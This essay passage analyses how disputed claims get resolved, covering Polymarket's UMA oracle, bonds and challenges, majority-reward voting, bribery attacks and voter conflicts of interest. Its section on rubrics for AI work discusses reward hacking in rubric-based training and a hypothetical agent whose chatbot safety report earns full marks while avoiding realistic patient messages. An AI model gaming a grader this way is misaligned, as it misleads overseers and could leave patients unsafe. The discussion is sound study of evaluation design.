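When a question's wording is unclear, its creator can clarify it. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 clarifications by creators on 1,350 questions, about 0.7% of the total. He matched each clarification with the requests it applied to. A request is a formal call to the oracle for an answer, and a question gets a second one if a dispute restarts the process. In 1,426 (83%) of the 1,711 resulting pairs, the creator made the clarification after the request existed but before anyone had proposed an answer.

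Most of the clarifications behind that figure arrived while the question was open and unanswered, so it isn't evidence that creators clarify late. Polymarket's newer contracts create the request when they set up the question, and the median wait for a first proposed answer was two to nine days, depending on the contract version. Some clarifications may have come before anything relevant had happened, and others may have come after the event and effectively chosen the winner. Nechepurenko couldn't tell these cases apart, because nobody recorded when the outside evidence for each question appeared. In 51 pairs the clarification came after the oracle had settled the request, though he found no proof that any of these changed a result.

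Anyone who bought before a clarification bought under different wording. That is reasonable when the clarification fixes an honest oversight, but harder to justify when the person clarifying can already see who will gain. A rule against clarifications after the event would reduce this risk but would leave more bad wording in place.

### How much better drafting would help

An experiment by Wen and colleagues seems to count against the advice to write better rules. They gave four language models the rules and timestamps of 1,098 Polymarket questions and asked whether each was later disputed. Half were, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best at 57%, followed by DeepSeek V3.1 at 54%, Qwen-Max at 47% and GPT-4o at 40%. Wen and colleagues conclude that the clarity of the rules is not decisive, and that disputes come mainly from events outside the text, such as conflicting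 reports and slow official confirmation.

The best model would be useless as a warning system. It flagged 34% of the disputed questions and about 20% of the others. Wen and colleagues found 558 disputed questions among 140,582, so at those rates the model would flag about 28,000 questions, of which fewer than 200 would be disputed.

Their conclusion about wording is less secure. GPT-4o's 40% on 1,098 questions is too far below half to be chance, and reversing all its answers would have given 60%, better than any of the four models. The text therefore did carry some information, but GPT-4o drew the wrong conclusions from it. One possible explanation is that creators write their most careful rules for subjects they expect to cause trouble, so thorough rules make a question look safe even though they are more common on contested ones. All four models are also well behind current ones.

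Vague wording can also cause disputes without being a good predictor of them. A dispute arises only when a rule contains a vague word and the event is a borderline case of it. If Zelensky had worn a navy two-piece with a tie, nobody would have argued, and "suit" would have seemed a good criterion. Suppose vague rules lead to a dispute one time in 50 and careful rules one time in 200. Careful drafting would then prevent three-quarters of the disputes that vague rules cause, but predicting a dispute for every vague rule would be wrong 98% of the time.

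The advice is sound for problems a drafter can foresee. Companies often disclose trades after making them, so a drafter who had written out a few awkward outcomes beforehand and asked two colleagues to rule on each would probably have spotted the gap in the Strategy question. But a drafter doing the same exercise might not have thought of a memorandum that was permanent in one clause and provisional in another.

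### Rubrics for AI work

Developers who score AI work write thousands of such criteria. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain or avoid, with points for each item. The judge, usually another language model, decides whether each item applies, and a formula adds up the points. This replaces one fuzzy judgement, such as whether a reply is good medical advice, with a dozen smaller ones, such as whether the reply tells the patient to call an ambulance.

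OpenAI's HealthBench is the best-known example in medicine. According to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), it has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's PaperBench (2025) uses rubrics to grade research. It tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and splits the work into 8,316 separately graded requirements, which OpenAI developed with the papers' authors.

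Splitting a judgement into separate criteria makes it easier to inspect, because a developer can see where an answer lost points. But it may still be unclear whether an answer meets a given criterion. HealthBench compared its model grader's decisions with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 of 0.709. Macro-F1 averages how well a judge identifies the criteria an answer meets and how well it identifies those it doesn't, and a perfect score is 1. Physicians agreed with each other about as closely, so they disagreed fairly often about whether the same reply met the same criterion.

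The criteria can be wrong as well. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) checked a related benchmark, HealthBench Professional, against medical guidelines, using a language model and some manual verification. Of 985 clinical criteria, the relevant guideline supported 881, did not include 67 and contradicted 28. The points assigned to each criterion are harder to check than the criteria themselves, because a guideline may recommend two things without ranking them. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for weighting its criteria without a transparent rationale.

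### A bad report that gets full marks

The company with the medical chatbot could write a rubric for its agent's safety report:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| The agent ran at least 2,000 conversations and attached the logs | 20 |
| The questions cover at least ten emergencies, including heart attack and stroke | 20 |
| The report defines "dangerous advice" and gives examples | 15 |
| The report gives the rate of dangerous advice with a margin of error | 15 |
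| The report cites real medical literature | 10 |
| The report has a section on limitations | 10 |
| The report calls the chatbot safe without giving a figure | −10 |

Developers who train models on rubrics often use a formula like the one in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026). An answer earns the points of each desirable item it contains and of each undesirable item it avoids, and the formula divides the sum by the total number of points, ignoring minus signs. In symbols, the score is

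R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ|wₖ|,

where wₖ is the points for item k, gₖ is 1 if the judge finds the item in the answer and 0 if not, and Σ₊ and Σ₋ add up the desirable and undesirable items. The points in the table come to 100.

Now suppose the agent runs 2,000 conversations, forty of them about heart attacks, and all forty patients report crushing pain in the chest and left arm. It defines dangerous advice as an instruction that would harm the patient, so a reply that recommends antacids without mentioning an ambulance doesn't count. It finds no dangerous replies and correctly calculates that the true rate for questions like these is probably below 0.15%. It cites three real papers and says in its limitations section that it tested only in English. The report scores 100 out of 100, but it gives the company almost no idea of what reply a frightened person will get if they describe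 their symptoms less clearly, for example as "bad heartburn since lunch, arm feels weird".

A second agent tests the chatbot on 400 messages that real patients sent to a telephone service. It finds that the chatbot missed nine emergencies and advises against release. The agent loses 20 points for running too few conversations, so its report scores lower even though it is more useful.

The company could add 20 points for questions that resemble real patients' messages. The first report would still get 100 out of 120, or 83%, because six minor strengths can make up for one fatal fault. A better rule would reject any report that fails this item, whatever it scores on the others. But then the result depends on whether the questions are realistic, which is the fuzzy judgement the company started with.

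### Training on a rubric

An agent might produce the bad report by accident, but training makes such reports more likely because it rewards whatever scores well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, using rubric scores as the reward. A weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored some training runs and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, scored others. They checked both judges against a panel of three frontier models.

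With the weaker judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge newly credited at each stage. In medicine, the share of these that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weaker judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger one. Both judges made much the same mistakes. They credited answers that met half of a two-part criterion, inferred statements that the answers never made, or accepted answers on roughly the right topic. Splitting two-part criteria in a rubric can reduce the first kind of mistake.

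A stronger judge did not solve the other problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these datasets carried positive points, so an extra claim could earn points but never lose them. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that this explains the result, though their evidence is only correlational. The judges without rubrics were also language models, and their preferences are not ground truth either.

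Including penalties in a rubric may help. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written medical summaries, and counted 12,218 criteria for content to avoid out of 41,180. In two recent medical benchmarks that *EvidenceAgentBench* describes, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models. But as with other criteria, rubric writers have to specify in advance which faults to penalize.

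Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found a similar pattern within rubrics. As the total score rose, the scores for some aspects of quality fell, because the model favoured the aspects that more criteria covered. One of their remedies compares answers on each aspect separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Neither method can reward qualities that the rubric's author left out. To fill those gaps, Xia and colleagues infer the missing aspects from an overall preference between answers, which brings back the single fuzzy judgement that the rubric was supposed to replace.

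### Why no specification covers every case

Economists and lawyers have met this problem in contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield argue that an AI system's reward is incomplete for the same reasons a contract is. The parties can't foresee everything, writing down every possibility would cost more than it's worth, and a court can't verify some conditions.

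Incomplete contracts work because courts and customs fill the gaps. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes loses no reward if it breaks the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want researchers to build AI that can fill gaps as people do, by working out what the surrounding community would expect.

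Language models have since become good at part of this. Most would explain, if asked, that a safety test should include patients who describe their symptoms badly. But an agent can know what the company would want and still write for the rubric, because training rewarded it for doing so. More drafting won't fix this, so before the agent starts work, the company should also choose someone with the authority to reject a report that scores 100. The agent's developer will reasonably object that it can't predict that person's decisions. The company can partly address this by requiring written reasons and adding them to the rules for the next report, as courts do with precedents.

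## Claims that stand unless someone pays to challenge them

Someone with the authority to reject a report has to read it first. If a company's agents produce hundreds of reports a month, paying an expert to read them all may cost more than the agents save. An optimistic oracle avoids most of this work by accepting every claim that nobody challenges in time. The claimant deposits a bond, a challenger can win part of it by showing that the claim is false, and a judge reviews only the claims that are challenged. This keeps the cost of judging low when challenges are rare, but it works only if somebody checks the claims.

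### From a proposed answer to a vote

Suppose a Polymarket question asks whether a bill will pass by Friday, and it passes on Thursday. Someone proposes the answer "yes" and deposits a bond, which is typically $750 according to Polymarket. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to challenge the answer by depositing the same amount. If nobody does, "yes" becomes final and the proposer gets the bond back plus a small reward. PolymarketGuide's *Proposal*, part of an independent guide to the site, gives $2 as an example.

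After the first challenge, the software opens a new request and someone proposes an answer again. Nechepurenko found that this took a median of 5 to 48 minutes, depending on the version of the contracts. The new answer also becomes final after two hours if nobody challenges it. A second challenge sends the question to the holders of UMA's token, who debate it for a day or two and then vote over about 48 hours. Polymarket says a disputed question takes four to six days in all.

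Because of the restart, traders don't have to wait for a vote when the first answer was a simple mistake. UMA's voters still rule on the first request, but according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a firm that audits smart contracts, the market follows the newer one.

According to UMA's *FAQs*, a challenger who wins gets half of the proposer's $750 bond, or $375, and one who loses forfeits $750. If a proposer earns $2 for each correct answer and challengers catch every wrong one, the proposer has to be right 99.7% of the time to break even, because one lost bond cancels the rewards from 375 correct answers.

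### Approved proposers and new contracts

Many inexperienced people proposed answers anyway. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) adds that some users encouraged newcomers to propose bad answers, then challenged those answers to collect the payment for catching errors.

UMA's remedy was a list of approved proposers, which its token holders voted to support in August 2025. To join, a proposer needed at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy above 95%. The first 37 addresses on the list had made 96% of recent proposals and were right 99.7% of the time, while everyone else was right 85.8% of the time. At those rates, 10,000 proposals would include about 29 wrong answers from the 37 addresses and 57 from the rest, so about two-thirds of the errors would come from 4% of the proposals.

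UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. A comparison of two months can't rule out other causes, such as easier questions, but the fall is about as large as expected from the earlier error rates. UMA has since relaxed the entry rule to five proposals in six months, and the list had grown to 177 addresses by November 2025.

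Critics saw the whitelist of proposers as a step towards centralisation. The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) notes that the first 37 addresses included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the company behind UMA. Nechepurenko found that a single address made 66% of the proposals on the managed contracts in September 2025 and 45% in November. But anyone can still challenge an answer, and the 64 challenges that November came from 39 addresses. Polymarket decides which questions use the whitelist, and its help page still says anyone can propose.

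Polymarket has since deployed a new set of contracts, called Protocol V2, which keeps the bonds, the challenge window and the restart. The main change is who runs the process. According to OpenZeppelin's July 2026 audit of the code, UMA now owns the contract that connects Polymarket to the oracle, and UMA's staff open each request and choose its bond, reward and challenge window. An answer counts only after an authorised account has settled the request, and the code sets no limit on how long that may take. Polymarket also now uses a Chainlink price feed to settle its questions about whether a price will go up or down, with no proposals or disputes.

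### How often people object, and to what

Published dispute rates for UMA range from 0.2% to 2%, mostly because the sources count different things. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket through November 2025, or 1.0%. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts questions, so a question disputed twice appears once. It found 2,358 questions with at least one dispute, less than 1% of those Polymarket had settled through UMA.

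Kota gives about 1.5% for UMA's oracle as a whole, which also serves other customers. UMA's own figures for the whole oracle were 1.67% when it had settled about 22,000 claims, 2% in the spring of 2025 and 1.3% that August.

The 0.2% is the share of contracts that trigger a UMA vote, according to a Polymarket spokeswoman quoted in *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*. Most disputes end with the restart, before any vote that binds the market. Nechepurenko found 253 disputes that came after a restart, or 0.16% of all proposals, so the spokeswoman was probably counting only those. She may instead have been using recent data, because the rate for all disputes on the managed contracts was only 0.26%.

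Most successful challenges seem to concern timing. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, classified 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026:

| Ruling | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 1,792 | 54% |
| Yes | 823 | 25% |
| No | 640 | 19% |
| Unknown | 68 | 2% |

"Too early" means that an answer was proposed before the rules allowed one, even if it later proved right. In July 2025, a trader proposed results for all 40 drivers in a NASCAR race one minute after Denny Hamlin crossed the line first. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* reports that the oracle rejected the answers as premature, although officials confirmed Hamlin's win after inspecting the cars. At $750 per driver on each side, the bonds would total $60,000, for a market worth $10,000.

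UMA has said that more than 80% of disputes are about timing, but it counted what people argued about, while Liu and colleagues counted how votes ended. Either way, the record mostly shows that people catch premature answers, which anyone can spot by comparing the proposal's timestamp with the rules. It is much weaker evidence of how well challengers catch errors that take experts hours to find. The "yes" and "no" rulings add little evidence on this, because the classification doesn't show whether they upheld or overturned the proposed answer.

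### When it pays to check

Suppose a checker can't tell in advance which claims are false. Let p be the share of claims that are false, c the cost of checking one claim, and R the reward for catching a false one. The checker pays c every time but earns R only for the false claims, so the average profit per claim is pR − c. Checking pays only when

p > c/R.

If a check costs $20 and the reward for finding a false claim is $375, checkers break even when 20/375, or about 5%, of claims are false. Below that rate, people who check for the reward lose money.

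This makes it hard to get rid of the last few errors. Diligent checking makes claimants careful, so false claims become rare and checking becomes unprofitable. The checkers then leave, and claimants can be careless again. Blockchain researchers call this the verifier's dilemma. Competition raises the threshold further because only the first challenger gets paid. If three equally fast people check the same claims, each can expect a third of the reward, and the threshold rises to 16%.

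Polymarket's error rate is far below either figure. UMA's accuracy figures from mid-2025 imply that about 0.9% of proposals were wrong, so checking every proposal for a $375 reward was profitable only if each check cost less than about $3.20. Checkers earn less when proposers make fewer mistakes, so for the approved proposers alone, at 0.3% wrong, the limit was about $1.10. In their simulations of UMA voters, Liu and colleagues assume that a check costs $0.20 with AI help, $1 for about five minutes of human work and $4 for about twenty. At those costs, spending five minutes on each answer from an approved proposer would barely make a profit, and spending twenty would lose money.

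People check Polymarket's answers for other reasons too. A trader with $10,000 on "no" has a strong reason to challenge a false "yes", whatever the bond pays. Someone who watched the match already knows the score, so checking takes almost no effort. Checkers can also choose which answers to check. If "yes" was trading at 3 cents an hour ago, a proposed "yes" is much more likely than average to be wrong.

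### What silence proves

The oracle accepts any claim that nobody challenges. Such a claim may be true, but it may also be false and have gone unchallenged because nobody read it or because checking it would have cost more than the reward.

How much silence is worth depends on d, the chance that someone challenges a claim if it is false. If nobody challenges true claims, the share of unchallenged claims that are false is

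p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).

Suppose 5% of claims are false. If people challenge 90% of the false ones, only about 0.5% of the unchallenged claims are false. If they challenge 10%, about 4.5% are false, so the company learns almost nothing from the lack of a challenge. Both systems would look healthy from the outside, with dispute rates of 4.5% in the first and 0.5% in the second, and someone who took disputes as a sign of trouble would prefer the second.

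Accuracy figures can mislead in the same way. Nechepurenko found that between September and November 2025, 99.8% to 99.9% of first proposals on the managed contracts matched the final answer. He warns against reading this as a general accuracy rate. An unchallenged proposal becomes the final answer, so it matches even if it is false. UMA doesn't explain how it scores its proposers, but if it also compares their proposals with final answers, its 99.7% figure has the same flaw.

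### A bond on the chatbot report

The company with the medical chatbot could require the agent's developer to deposit a bond on the claim that the chatbot is safe, and invite outsiders to challenge it. Suppose a proper review takes a doctor and a safety engineer a day each and costs $2,000. With a $375 reward, nobody would do it for the money even if every report were false. If 5% of reports were false, the reward would have to be $40,000 to cover the cost of reviewing. UMA gives a winning challenger half the bond, so under its rule the developer would have to deposit $80,000. If 1% were false, the reward would have to be $200,000 and the bond $400,000, which many honest developers couldn't afford.

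The challenge window would also have to be longer, because two hours is enough to look up a football score but not to read 2,000 conversations and work out which patients are missing.

A larger bond doesn't help when the judge is unpredictable. Suppose a reviewer is sure that the report is wrong, and the chance that the judge will agree is q. Under UMA's rules, the reviewer wins half a bond with probability q and loses a whole one with probability 1 − q. Challenging is profitable on average only if q/2 > 1 − q, which means that q must be above two-thirds, whatever the size of the bond. A reviewer who finds a miscalculated error rate can expect q to be well above that. One who thinks the test questions sound too fluent may not, because competent experts could disagree about whether that matters. The reviewer would then leave the more serious fault unchallenged. Even if the winner received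 the whole bond, q would still have to be above one-half.

The company would also have no traders betting against its claim. The patients a bad report would harm don't know it exists. An insurer or a rival developer might have enough at stake to check it, though a rival also has reason to exaggerate what it finds. So when AI work has no clear right answer, a bond and an open invitation to challenge will mostly catch errors that are cheap to find and easy to prove.

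### Planted errors and random audits

One way to keep people checking is to plant false claims and pay whoever catches them. Truebit's design randomly required the party doing the work to submit a wrong answer, and it offered a jackpot to whoever noticed. Suppose 1% of safety reports are false, a review costs $2,000 and the reward is $40,000. If the company plants flaws in another 4% and withdraws those reports before anyone relies on them, 5% of reports will earn a reward, and reviewing will break even.

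Planting flaws doesn't make the reviews any cheaper. For every 100 reports, the company would pay $160,000 in rewards for the flaws it planted, while commissioning all 100 reviews directly would cost $200,000. It would save only the $40,000 that developers forfeit for real errors. But it could measure how well the reviewers do, because it knows how many flaws it planted and can count how many they found. That measure depends on the quality of the planted flaws. A changed number in a table is easy to plant and easy to find, but a test set that subtly omits the patients who matter is much harder to write. Reviewers who learn what planted flaws look like may also stop looking for anything else.

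Random audits save more money because they don't require a review of every report. After the challenge window closes, the company picks, say, one report in ten and pays experts to review it in full, much as radiology departments have a second doctor reread a sample of scans. This costs $200 per report on average, and the auditors get paid whether or not they find anything. Audits can also deter cheating. If a developer gains $5,000 from a false report but has a 10% chance of losing its bond instead, cheating loses money on average once the bond exceeds $45,000. If the auditors recognise only half of the false reports they read, the bond has to exceed $95,000.

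Audits also estimate what share of unchallenged claims are false, which dispute rates can't do. If auditors find four false reports in a random sample of 100 that nobody challenged, the true rate is probably between 1% and 10%. That estimate is imprecise, but far more informative than the lack of challenges alone.

The estimate covers only errors that the auditors can recognise. Raising the reward or auditing more often will not expose a mistake that every available reviewer makes.

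## Votes that pay for agreeing with the majority

Paying people to catch errors works only if someone competent rules on what they report. UMA leaves that to its token holders. It pays them for voting with the majority, because nobody has an answer key that would let it pay them for being right. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the blockchain Ethereum, proposed this kind of vote in 2014 under the name SchellingCoin. The prediction market Augur and the online court Kleros reward their voters in much the same way.

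### The game behind the vote

The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people can often coordinate without talking. Two people who have to meet in New York but can't contact each other might both go to Grand Central Station, because each expects the other to. An answer that people choose for this reason is called a Schelling point.

In SchellingCoin, coin holders vote by secret ballot on a question of fact. Schuh (2026), in *Accord*, a design for a blockchain court, gives the payoff for a holder with h coins as

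π = +δh for voting with the majority, and −δh for voting against it,

where δ is a fixed rate. At a rate of 1%, someone with 1,000 coins gains or loses 10. A simpler version pays 10 for matching the majority and nothing otherwise:

| | You vote "yes" | You vote "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote "yes" | 10 | 0 |
| Most others vote "no" | 0 | 10 |

The payoffs in the table don't depend on which answer is true. If everyone else votes "yes", a voter who switches to "no" loses 10, even if "no" is true. A unanimous vote for any answer, however absurd, is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no voter can gain by changing only their own vote.

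The designers hope that voters will settle on the truth because it is the easiest answer to expect from others. This is plausible for a question like who won the World Cup final, because everyone can look up the right answer, and voters who wanted to lie would first have to agree on one of many wrong answers.

Williams and Peterson (2019), in *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles*, count an outcome as true only if it is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If no outcome meets that test, the correct response is "invalid", even if one of the outcomes actually happened. They also doubt that Schelling's idea applies to blockchains at all. He was describing people who can't talk freely or can't make binding agreements, whereas token holders can discuss a vote on Reddit and use a smart contract to commit to how they'll vote.

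### Predicting the other voters

Let q be the chance that most voters will say "yes". Under the simpler rule, voting "yes" earns 10q on average and voting "no" earns 10(1 − q), so "yes" pays better whenever q is above one-half. A voter's own opinion matters only as a clue to how the others will vote.

The company with the medical chatbot could hire outside reviewers and pay them this way. One reviewer notices that none of the 2,000 test questions sounds like it came from a frightened patient, and is 90% sure that the safety report is unsound. She also thinks there is a 70% chance that most other reviewers will miss this and approve the report. Approving it earns her 7 on average, while rejecting it earns her 3. Reviewers will usually lose money if they reject a report because of a fault that few others are likely to notice.

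*SoK*, a survey of blockchain prediction markets (Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark, 2025), compares such votes to a Keynesian beauty contest. Keynes described a newspaper competition that readers won by choosing the faces most other readers would choose, so their own taste helped them little.

A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2026) argues that many disputes, perhaps most, have no Schelling point, because if the right outcome were obvious, the parties would probably have settled to avoid the cost of a hearing. That argument is too pessimistic about UMA, whose voters often only have to decide whether an answer came too early. But it fits the disputes over Zelensky's suit and the "permanent" peace deal, where everyone had the same evidence and still disagreed.

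When the truth isn't obvious, voters can look for something else to agree on, such as an earlier ruling or the opinion of a large token holder. One example is a question about whether President Trump would talk to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in March 2026. About $12 million depended on it, according to *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*, an investigation for *Barron's* (Devor, 2026). Trump told reporters that he had spoken to Xi about the Iran war, but Chinese state media, which often report the two leaders' calls, never confirmed it.

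On the evening of 29 March, a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "yes" vote on UMA's Discord server. The price of "yes" climbed to 96.5 cents, although there were no new reports of a call. Polymarket then said there was no consensus of credible reporting that the two had spoken. Dozens of voters switched, and the market paid out on "no".

Those voters may reasonably have thought that Polymarket had the authority to interpret its own question. In the dispute over Strategy's bitcoin sale, a trader quoted in The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* argued that UMA's voters had to ratify Polymarket's rules even if they found the outcome ridiculous. But if voters always follow Polymarket's clarification, the vote adds little to a ruling by Polymarket.

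### A bribe that costs nothing

In January 2015, Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, described a way to corrupt these votes for free, which he credited to the computer scientist Andrew Miller. Take a question whose true answer is Y, and a briber who wants X to win. Majority voters earn 10 as before. The briber promises 11 to everyone who votes for X, but only if X loses:

| | You vote Y | You vote X |
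|---|---|---|
| Most others vote Y | 10 | 11, from the briber |
| Most others vote X | 0 | 10 |

Voting X now pays more whatever the others do. If the attack fails and Y wins, an X voter gets 11 and a Y voter gets 10, and if X wins, an X voter gets 10 and a Y voter gets nothing. If all the voters care only about money, they all vote X, so X wins and the briber owes nothing.

The briber needs voters to believe the promise, and can convince them by locking the money in a smart contract. With 101 voters, at most 50 can vote for X without X winning, so the contract needs to hold only 50 × 11, or 550. A secret ballot doesn't prevent the deal. In the usual scheme, a voter first publishes a scrambled version of the vote, then later reveals the vote along with the secret number that unscrambles it. Schuh points out that a voter can give a briber that number early to prove how they voted.

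One defence, which Buterin credits to Paul Sztorc, the designer of an early prediction market, is to require a large deposit from voters and take more of it from the minority when the vote is closer. If a losing voter forfeits 1,000, the bribe has to exceed 1,010, and the briber must lock up more than 50,000 instead of 550. That will deter small attackers, but a large one still gets the money back after winning. Honest dissenters also stand to lose more, so the reviewer who noticed the unrealistic questions would have even more reason to keep quiet.

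Another idea is to let each round of voting decide who deserved payment in the round before, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round as well. Buterin objects that corrupting one later round might be enough. If the briber pays everyone in that round outright, voters in the earlier rounds will expect to be rewarded for supporting the briber's preferred answer, and will vote for it.

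Voters could also try to cheat the briber. If 51 out of 100 vote for Y and 49 for X, Y wins and the X voters collect the bribe. Together the voters earn 51 × 10 + 49 × 11, or 1,049, more than the 1,000 they would earn if they all voted honestly. But each of the 51 would earn more by switching to X, and if two of them do, X wins.

Buterin conceded that such votes might work in practice even though they are unsound in theory, because some people are honest at their own expense. Bitcoin mining has a similar weakness and has survived. But a few weeks later, Buterin (2015) wrote in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that an attack costs nothing if the attacker is big enough to succeed.

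Blockchains that run on deposits face bribery too. Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, analysed bribes that reward a participant for misbehaving whether or not the attack works. They found that following the rules is not an equilibrium without penalties, but can be one if cheats lose their deposits. Such penalties work for offences that a program can prove, such as signing two conflicting versions of the ledger. No program can prove that someone voted dishonestly on a fuzzy question, so a voting system has to penalise whoever votes with the minority, and after a successful bribe those are the honest voters. Karakostas and colleagues also found that an attack can get cheaper when it badly damages the token's price, because the deposits at risk lose value too.

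### Condorcet's two conditions

The usual mathematical argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each of N voters has the same chance p of being right and they make their mistakes independently, then for an odd N the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. For three voters who are each right 60% of the time, this is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. Larger panels do better if p is above one-half and worse if it is below:

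| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 15 | 79% | 21% |
| 31 | 87% | 13% |

So the theorem requires competence, meaning that voters are right more often than not on the question they are judging. By definition, voters on a hard-to-supervise task don't meet this condition.

It also requires independence. Suppose that half the time all 31 voters rely on the same news article, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise each judges independently with the same accuracy. The majority is then right 74% of the time, not 87%, and adding voters cannot raise that above 80%. *ASTRAEA* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018), another design for a voting oracle, handles this by counting people whose beliefs depend on each other as a single player. That keeps the mathematics correct, but a real voting system cannot detect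 which voters read the same article.

Paying voters to agree with the majority makes their votes even less independent. The theorem assumes that people vote for what they believe, but this rule rewards them for finding out how others will vote. Debating the question on a Discord server may bring out evidence that some voters had missed, but it also shows everyone which way the vote is going.

### Who votes on UMA

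UMA gives one vote per token rather than per person. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a ruling. One person can own several wallets, so even fewer people may control those votes.

The *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation of these voters in May 2026. In *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*, Osipovich and Kessler (2026) wrote that more than 1,150 Polymarket bets had already led to disputes that year, that most of the voters were anonymous, and that nothing stopped them from voting on questions they had bet on. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that the newspaper linked at least 60% of active UMA voters directly to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had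 bet on the outcome. Benzinga's *Polymarket's Rough Weekend* (2026) adds that in most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

Devor found conflicts of interest more often. In a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that had gone to a UMA vote, 36 involved voters with active bets on the result, and all of those voters voted the way they had bet. The *Journal* and *Barron's* may have counted different sets of disputes or linked wallets to accounts differently, which could explain some of the gap between one in five and 36 in 50.

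Honest voters would also produce the perfect match between votes and bets, because someone who sincerely thinks the answer is "no" will bet on "no" and vote for it. Stronger evidence of dishonesty would be a voter who changed sides after selling a position, or who changed their reading of a rule depending on which reading paid. An earlier analysis by DL News is ambiguous in the same way. It found that prominent members of a trading chat had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and had rarely lost, but people who read the rules carefully would also be expected to do well. One of the members, who was among the ten biggest winners on seven disputed markets, denied any wrongdoing.

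UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcome. Polymarket said that voters lose part of their stake for an incorrect vote, which gives them a strong reason not to vote against a verifiable outcome, whatever they have bet. This argument is fairly persuasive about small holders. Suppose a voter has bet $5,000 on the wrong answer and would lose $100 of stake by ending up in the minority. If her vote has a 1% chance of changing the result, voting for the wrong answer gains her $50 on average, which is less than the $100 she would probably lose. A holder with a tenth of the votes would lose more stake in the minority, but has a real chance of deciding the result and pays no penalty if the wrong answer wins. Conflicts of interest are therefore much more dangerous when a few wallets hold most of the votes.

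An outsider could also buy votes. In May 2026, UMA's tokens were worth about $46 million in total, at 51 cents each, down 98% from their 2021 peak. Half of them would cost about $23 million at that price. A majority of the votes could cost more, because buying so many tokens would push up the price, or less, because not every holder votes. Schuh advises using a voting court only for disputes worth less than it would cost to capture the court by buying stake or bribing voters, whichever is cheaper. Some Polymarket questions attract over $100 million in trading, but a corrupt ruling could win less than that, because the same contracts change hands many times. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covers a July 2026 lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling questions is open to manipulation.

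### The Ukraine minerals vote

The best-known accusation of this kind concerns a Polymarket question from early 2025 on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. UMA's voters ruled "yes" in the last week of March, although Ukraine and the United States did not sign a deal until 30 April.

Schuh writes that one actor with about 25% of UMA's voting power changed the outcome of this $7 million market. Critics at the time said a single large holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, and called it an attack on the oracle. Polymarket told users that the ruling went against both their expectations and its own clarification. It called the situation unprecedented and said it was working with UMA's team to prevent a repeat. But it gave no refunds, saying the market itself had not failed.

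Other traders thought the large holders were regulars who voted in every dispute and had no bets on this one. They believed these holders had ignored the clarification and voted for the side they expected to win, to collect the reward and avoid the penalty.

The large holder's 25% of the votes couldn't have settled the question alone. If a ruling needed 65%, another 40% had to come from the remaining 75%, which is more than half of everyone else's votes. Some of those voters may have believed that the two governments had agreed in substance. Others may have seen which side the large holder was on and voted the same way for fear of losing their stake. Rahman and colleagues cite the case as an example of this fear. We can't tell from the voting record which motive was more common, but a rule that pays for agreement gives a large holder influence over other people's votes as well as its own.

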